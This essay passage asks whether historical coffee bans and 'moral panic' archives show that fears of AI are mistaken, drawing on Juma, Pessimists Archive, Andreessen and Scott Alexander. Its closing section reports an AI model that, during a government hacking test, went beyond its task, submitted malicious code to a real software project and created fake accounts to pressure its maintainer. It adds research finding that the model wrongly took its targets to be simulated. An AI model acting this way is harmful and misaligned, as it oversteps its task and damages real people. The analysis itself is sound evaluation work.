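Some readers took the book mainly as a case against regulation. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that resistance to coffee was spurred by rent seeking, the use of political influence to gain income at other people's expense. The reviewer describes the case studies as moving from areas where regulation seems most ridiculous to areas where it has a "semi-plausible rationale." That order puts coffee among the areas where regulation seems most ridiculous, but the three famous bans offer less evidence of rent seeking than of any other motive. Still, the reviewer thought enthusiasts for innovation should take incumbents' objections more seriously.

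Carden wrote that few things had been as constant as government interference with liberty, and that coffee showed how keen governments are to interfere "when power and treasure are at stake." He ended by wondering which of today's worries would puzzle our children. He didn't mention AI, but his question comes close to the point others later used coffee to make. Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* argues that innovators should generally be free to proceed without prior approval, called Juma's book the decade's best on technology policy.

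Trembath disagreed with this reading. He wrote that it would be foolish to "laugh off social resistance" and cheer for every new technology. Most people are far removed from where their technologies come from, so he thought public skepticism was inevitable and appropriate, especially if nobody had consulted the public first. His reading fits Juma's interviews better than Carden's does.

### Pessimists Archive and its coffee episode

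Louis Anslow created and curates Pessimists Archive. The journalist Jason Feifer hosted its podcast, which began under the same name and is now called Build For Tomorrow. The archive's stated aim is to educate people about "technophobia and moral panics." A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the danger that prompts it. According to the site, the best antidote to fear of the new is "looking back at fear of ..." which allows rational debate without panic or protectionism by incumbents. The site also lists organizations that support the project in order to encourage and defend technological progress.

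Anslow collects and posts copies of old newspaper articles about technologies such as typewriters, radio and cars. A columnist for the Daily Maverick, who found the articles amusing in hindsight, notes that the most alarmed passages are highlighted in yellow. Anslow shares Juma's interest in incumbents, but he begins by classing the old fears as panics, whereas Juma began by asking what the frightened people had to lose.

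The coffee episode is more careful than this might suggest. Feifer divides five hundred years of objections into claims that coffee harms people's health and claims that it makes them dangerous to their rulers. He repeats the popular errors about the Meccan ban, including the satirical verses and the sultan's quick reversal, but he labels the drownings under Murad IV as legend.

The evidence Juma presents on health does go against the alarm. He cites a French physician who said that coffee dried up the cerebrospinal fluid and caused paralysis and impotence. He also describes C. W. Post, who began making a coffee substitute called Postum in 1895, advertised it with warnings about "coffee heart" and lost eyesight, and was a millionaire by 1897. Post's commercial motive is as clear as that of any incumbent Juma describes, but Post was selling the newer product.

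The alarm then gained some scientific support. By the 1980s researchers had associated coffee with more than a hundred diseases and disorders, and the share of Americans drinking it fell from 58 percent in 1977 to 50 percent in 1988. Peter Martin, a psychiatrist at Vanderbilt University, told Feifer that coffee drinkers in those studies were also more likely to smoke and drink alcohol. Once researchers accounted for these habits, he said, coffee looked good for health. Feifer discloses that people in the coffee industry had first approached Martin about founding an institute for coffee studies, and he does not claim that coffee is good for everyone in any quantity.

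Feifer reaches a different conclusion about politics. The coffee writer Mark Pendergrast told him that people had planned many revolutions, including the American and the French, in coffeehouses. Feifer then asks whether the drink itself had helped, and says that "paranoid government officials may have actually been onto something." Martin gave this modest support, saying that coffee doesn't put ideas into anyone's head but may help people focus and find solutions.

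The concession is about coffee as a drug, but Feifer concedes more in his account of the coffeehouses. If people did plan revolutions there, the rulers had correctly identified a threat to themselves. Feifer sides with the customers, and most listeners will too, but disliking what a ruler wanted to protect doesn't show that he had nothing to fear.

Feifer also mentions a harm that coffee's critics missed. Coffee growing depended on slavery in many parts of the world, as did the sugar that Europeans increasingly put in the drink. He says this didn't particularly concern coffee drinkers at the time. He still ends by calling coffee an innovation that "will benefit all who use it," and predicts that any future ban would surely not last long. His last example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who taxed coffee heavily and told his subjects to drink beer, as he and his ancestors had. Frederick's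 successor lifted the coffee monopoly. The episode is entirely about coffee, and Feifer draws no conclusion about AI.

### From old alarms to AI

In March 2023, the Archive's newsletter ran a guest post, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023), that compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who in 1968 predicted mass famine. McKenzie wrote that history would prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong as Ehrlich." He also argued that false alarms do harm, citing forced sterilization in India and China's one-child policy, and said that holding back AI would cause deaths by delaying new drugs.

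McKenzie made one argument about the technology itself. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a rogue AI to a child playing a chess engine, and McKenzie replied that chess is a bounded game that a computer can practice millions of times, unlike the real world. Whether or not it is correct, this reply doesn't depend on Ehrlich.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, brought the Archive to a larger audience that June. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen's essay ran to nearly 7,000 words and dismissed "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI. Andreessen claimed that every new technology that matters had set off a moral panic. He named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples, but not coffee. He credited Pessimists Archive with documenting these panics and said that "their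 history makes the pattern vividly clear" (quoted in bakingpixel, *a16z*, 2023).

Andreessen acknowledged that many new technologies had led to bad outcomes, including some that were otherwise enormously beneficial, so a moral panic doesn't show that there is nothing to worry about. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes his statement that a panic takes "what may be a legitimate concern" and inflates it into hysteria. On this account, the history can make a reader suspicious of a warning's tone, but someone still has to examine the concern. Andreessen then discussed individual risks, including extinction and unemployment.

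On 31 December 2023, the technology writer Daniel Jeffries posted a Twitter thread about past fears of coffee and present fears of AI. Scott Alexander, who answered it on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized its reasoning as saying that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. Alexander was mocking the thread, so his summary may be blunter than what Jeffries meant. He named the imagined disaster the "coffeepocalypse." The argument from coffee, as it can be called, is that alarm about AI is probably unfounded because alarm about coffee was. Juma never made this argument, and Feifer came close to it but didn't make it either.

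Anslow comes closer in an Audible interview, *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)*. According to its description, he argues that the present hysteria about AI is about power and not safety, and names "Seven Deadly Cynics," groups ranging from politicians to protectionists, who have tried to ban everything from coffee to the Walkman. This resembles Juma's third source of opposition, the fear of losing power, but Juma allows that the concerns may also be legitimate. Podcast descriptions tend to overstate things, and Anslow makes at least one exception. McBride's *New Podcast* introduces another conversation with him, which covers coffee and "the only AI fear worth serious consideration." The written introduction doesn't name that fear, but the phrase implies that even the Archive's founder doesn't think history refutes every worry about AI.

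In 2026 Anslow has been matching AI news with older episodes. In March, Pessimists Archive's *New York Once Banned Free Legal Advice Over Radio* compared a New York bill on AI legal advice with the fate of *Good Will Court*, a radio program that gave free legal advice to people who often couldn't afford a lawyer. By 1936 it was one of the ten most popular shows in America. Bar associations, incumbents that clearly had something to lose, complained about the program. A New York court ruled that lawyers who gave such advice on air were guilty of professional misconduct, and the program lost its sponsors and closed.

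Anslow's claim that the bill "seeks to prevent use of AI for legal aid" is too simple. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the bill would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. The commentary criticizes the bill, arguing that its vague wording would reach well beyond impersonation, but accepts that a chatbot that invents a bar number and gives harmful advice is a real problem for consumers.

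In October Anslow recalled the 1976 dispute over a mathematical proof that relied on a computer, and asked readers of Pessimists Archive whether it reminded them of anything. His June post there, *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), makes a longer comparison between Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software, and SATAN, a program that did something similar for computer networks. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who wrote SATAN, released it to the public in April 1995. The security expert Donn Parker warned that the internet was about to be "completely wrecked." People downloaded the program more than 10,000 times in a few weeks, and no such collapse followed.

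Anslow also reports that the internet did not become as secure as Farmer had hoped and that hackers defaced the CIA's website the next year, so his account is not a simple story of a false alarm. He notes that Mythos can repair the flaws it finds, which SATAN could not, and that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, whereas anyone could download SATAN. He ends by asking, without answering, whether there is a lesson in the older case or whether "it is different this time."

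## Whether the coffee bans tell us anything about AI

People who make the argument from coffee rarely spell out its steps, which are roughly these:

1. People once feared coffee and coffeehouses enough to ban them.
2. Their fears were mistaken.
3. Fears of new technologies usually turn out the way the fears of coffee did.
4. AI resembles those earlier technologies in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore, fears of AI are probably mistaken.

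People might word the argument differently, but it needs something like premises 3 and 4 to support a conclusion about AI. Premise 1 is true, but the other three are open to dispute.

### Failed bans and popular products

The fears about coffee could have been right even though the bans failed and coffee became one of the most popular drinks in the world. People often cite these two facts to support premise 2, but a ban can fail because its legal basis is weak or because the government needs the tax revenue, as happened in London. People also readily adopt things that harm them, especially if the harm comes decades later.

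The Ottomans banned tobacco at the same time as they closed the coffeehouses, and Murad IV punished smokers much more harshly than coffee drinkers. Both bans lapsed, both products spread around the world, and tobacco now kills millions of people a year. Someone in 1700 who concluded that both were harmless because they had survived prohibition and become popular would have been badly wrong about tobacco.

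The sultan's council opposed tobacco because it was worried about fires and the price of wax, not lung cancer. So a product can be dangerous even when its first critics give poor reasons.

### Was coffee bad for people's health?

The health claims against coffee were largely wrong. Emadi and Kamangar (2025), in *Coffee’s Impact on Health and Well-Being*, conclude that moderate coffee drinking does more good than harm. They cite a pooled analysis of 40 studies, covering 3.8 million people, in which the risk of death was lowest at about three and a half cups a day, 15 percent below the risk for people who drank none. They also cite a study that bears on the old charge that coffee clouds the mind, in which drivers who took caffeine to stay awake had 63 percent lower odds of crashing than drivers who did not.

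Medical opinion of coffee changed only recently. Kamangar, who trained as a doctor in the 1980s, told Scientific American that he used to ask patients about coffee along with alcohol and smoking, implying that it was bad for them.

Most of this evidence is observational, so coffee drinkers may differ from other people in ways that researchers have not fully accounted for. Marcus and Hu (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of a scientific statement on caffeine and the heart, call for more randomized trials. Experts also disagree on some details, such as whether coffee is linked to high blood pressure. Emadi and Kamangar say it is not. The American Heart Association's *Is coffee bad for your heart?* (2026) reports that people who drank one to three cups a day were more likely to develop high blood pressure, while people who drank more than three were less likely to. This odd pattern may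 not be an effect of coffee.

Some early worries about coffee persist. Randomized trials have linked a compound in unfiltered coffee, including Turkish and boiled coffee, to higher "bad" cholesterol. Emadi and Kamangar advise pregnant women to keep below 200 milligrams of caffeine a day, and note that too much can cause anxiety or disturb sleep. The American Heart Association considers up to 400 milligrams a day, or three to five cups, safe for most adults. But none of these effects resembles the paralysis and impotence that coffee's early critics predicted.

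### Were the rulers right to worry?

The political fears were much better founded. In early 1660, when it was clear that the monarchy would return, the republican writer James Harrington was still holding Rota Club meetings at Miles's Coffeehouse in London. According to Cowan, the pamphlet that angered Charles II's court in November 1675 came from the earl of Shaftesbury and his circle, and one historian has called it the manifesto of the Whig party. A year later, the secretary of state discovered that two clerks in his office had been passing sensitive foreign news to writers of coffeehouse newsletters. The historian Macaulay, in a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, described coffeehouse opinion as a "new power in the state" that had long made the court uneasy.

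It is harder to show that coffeehouses brought down governments. James II's rule was already crumbling when he acted against coffeehouse news in 1688, and he fell after William of Orange landed with an army. In France, Camille Desmoulins urged a crowd outside the Café de Foy to take up arms on 12 July 1789, two days before the storming of the Bastille, but the crown was also nearly bankrupt and bread was expensive. Scott Alexander, in his 2024 reply to Jeffries, says that organizing in coffeehouses contributed to both revolutions, which seems about right.

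Both royalists and the opposition used coffeehouses. The historian Steven Pincus, cited in a University of Warwick essay, argued that coffeehouses had much broader support in 1675 than either king or Parliament had in 1642. Charles was right that they spread news and criticism he could not control, but it is less clear that he was right to think closing them would make his throne safer.

An October 2025 essay, *The Doomers Were Right*, defends past alarmists more broadly, arguing that many people who warned against new things were correct by their own standards, even though no catastrophe followed. People no longer recite poetry or sing together for entertainment as they once did, and their children no longer roam alone. Someone who valued those things would think that much had been lost. The scholars in Istanbul who complained that men were going to coffeehouses instead of mosques could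 also have been right by their own standards, and evidence that coffee was good for the liver would have done little to reassure them.

Readers of the essay raised some fair objections. One complained that the author had picked favorable cases, as the other side does. Another thought that some of the supposed causes of decline were milestones in trends that had begun earlier. The essay also deals mostly with warnings about lost customs and morals, so it offers little support for warnings that AI will kill everyone. But it shows that whether a fear was mistaken depends partly on what people were afraid of losing, which was also Juma's point about perceived loss.

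Premise 2 is therefore true of most of the health claims and false of a good part of the political ones.

### From one false alarm to the rest

Alexander's main objection is that even if premise 2 were entirely true, one failed alarm would prove almost nothing, because everyone already knew that people sometimes worry needlessly. He tried to find a better argument behind the coffee story. Its defenders may mean that most technologies turn out well, but then it is strange that they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or they may want to remind people of many other needless panics, but Alexander can list cases of too little alarm just as easily, such as tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. A reader would need to know which kind of mistake is more common.

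Tobacco belongs on Alexander's list only for later periods, since Murad IV was alarmed enough about it in the seventeenth century to kill people over it. Alexander's point holds for the twentieth century, when cigarettes became a mass habit long before governments acted on the danger.

Alexander noticed that he had once accepted a similar argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Russell uses the story to warn against being sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander concluded that such a story is useful for refuting someone who claims complete certainty, and for little else. The coffee story is likewise useful mainly against people who say that alarms are always justified, and hardly anyone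 says that.

A larger collection of false alarms would not necessarily help, because of the selection effect, the distortion that arises when someone chooses cases by how they turned out. A collector who keeps only false alarms could easily find ten whether 10 percent or 60 percent of alarms about technology had come true. Such a collection is equally likely in either case, so reading it should not change someone's estimate of how often alarms come true.

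Now suppose someone draws ten alarms at random from a very long list, and all ten are false. If 10 percent of alarms come true, the chance of this result is about 35 percent (0.9^10). If 60 percent come true, it is about 0.01 percent (0.4^10). The result is over 3,000 times more likely at the 10 percent rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate over the other. The ten cases might be the same ones as in the archive, but they count for more here only because nobody chose them for their outcome.

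We can't use Pessimists Archive to estimate how often alarms come true, because its stated subject is technophobia and moral panics. It doesn't follow the collector's rule strictly, though, as its mixed account of SATAN shows. Alexander's list of neglected dangers has the opposite bias, and he doesn't claim that it gives a rate.

Nobody appears to have published a study that samples past fears of technology without regard to how they turned out. Alexander thought that nobody had established which mistake is more common, and that doing so might be impossible in principle. A researcher would have to decide what counts as an alarm and how long to wait before calling it false. In 1985, a researcher would have recorded several health warnings about coffee as confirmed.

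Warnings that people act on are also hard to judge afterward, because the response may have prevented the harm. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people now remember this as a false alarm, and others as a disaster that the warnings prevented. Countries that did little also came through fairly well, which suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But those countries may have had fewer computers, or used software that foreign companies had already repaired. In a simple count of failed predictions, this case would be evidence against worrying, which may be a mistake.

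Premise 3 could still be true. But the evidence that people usually offer for it would look the same if it were false.

### What the coffee cases are good for

The coffee cases are more useful as examples of how people present their own interests as a concern for the public. Charles II complained in his proclamation that tradesmen were wasting their time, while his council was mainly worried about libels. The bar associations that attacked free legal advice on the radio had similarly mixed motives. It is sensible to ask who gains from a warning about AI, particularly when a company supports rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

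Asking what someone stands to gain from a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is correct, and the same question applies to people who offer reassurance. Andreessen, for example, invests in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern AI, warn that their own field may be dangerous, which incumbents defending an older product don't usually do.

The coffee bans are also a reasonable reply to anyone who argues that the present alarm about AI must have some basis because experts have never been so worried about a new thing. In 1511 Kha'ir Beg had physicians, sworn witnesses and the signatures of senior judges, and they were wrong about what coffee did to the mind.

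Prohibition does harm that its supporters tend to forget. In England, the men who had contracted to collect the excise asked the treasury to reduce what they owed because the crown was harassing the coffeehouses. Several hundred households would have lost their living at a few days' notice. There was political harm too. Richard Langhorne, who doubted that people would find a way around the proclamation, wrote that if the government "shew itselfe to feare the people," the people would hardly fear the government. Murad's prohibition of tobacco led to deaths. Anyone who proposes to ban or delay some kind of AI should have to account for the equivalent harms, including the loss of its benefits. These harms are reasons to choose a policy carefully, but they don't show that the danger is unreal.

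### How AI differs from coffee

That leaves premise 4, which is too general to assess as it stands. Coffee and AI are alike in some ways, but whether they are alike enough depends on which fear is being discussed.

Coffee took roughly two hundred years to get from Yemen to England's first coffeehouse, so jurists and magistrates in each city had time to watch what happened and change their minds. Less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the summer of 2026, when a government laboratory caught an AI model attacking a real software project. Juma had already said that AI differed from past cases partly because machines could learn faster than society could adjust. Doctors needed several centuries to judge coffee's health effects correctly. Speed leaves less time to correct such mistakes, though it doesn't make a technology harmful.

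Most mistakes about coffee were also easy to reverse. A drinker with palpitations could stop drinking it. In January 1681, Wiltshire magistrates closed William Pearce's coffeehouse in Warminster because he displayed seditious pamphlets, but he got his license back within six months. The people enslaved on coffee plantations had no such remedy. Some decisions about AI are easy to reverse too, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But once it has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

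The size of the worst case matters even more. The worst fears of coffee's opponents were ruined health, neglected religion and rebellion. Many fears about AI, including those about false news and idleness, are on this scale. Coffee is a fair comparison for these, but a poor one for the fear that AI could kill everyone. Nobody would have been left to record a past human extinction, so the lack of any recorded case is weak evidence that it cannot happen.

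People who argue from coffee also conclude only that fears of AI are "probably" mistaken. If a warning has a 10 percent chance of being right, people can reasonably ignore it when the danger is a bad night's sleep, but not when the danger is everyone's death. This reasoning has a well-known weakness, which Alexander acknowledges. If the imagined disaster is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any precaution, and nobody has a good theory of where to stop. So people still have to estimate how likely the danger is, and the history of coffee bans doesn't help them do that.

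The failure of the bans doesn't show that rules on AI would fail too. Charles II depended on local officials to enforce his orders, and many of them had little wish to close the coffeehouses. Anyone with beans and a pot could also make the drink at home. Training the most advanced AI models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can afford, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch. But AI might be harder to control than coffee once a model had been copied, or if a rival country refused to cooperate.

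The evidence is also of a different kind. Kha'ir Beg relied on men who testified that coffee had injured them, whereas researchers can put an AI model in a situation, watch what it does, and repeat the test with changes.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the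 maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

One possible excuse is that the model thought everything was part of the exercise. In its first report on the incident, AISI could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes later simulations of the test, in which the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

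This is far from showing that AI will kill everyone, and the test conditions were more permissive than those most users encounter. But the method is closer to the early trials of whether coffee drinkers could still reason than to Kha'ir Beg's assembly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believes it is in a simulation. A skeptic could argue that a model behaves differently when it has good reason to think its targets are real. Settling that would require more tests on the model.
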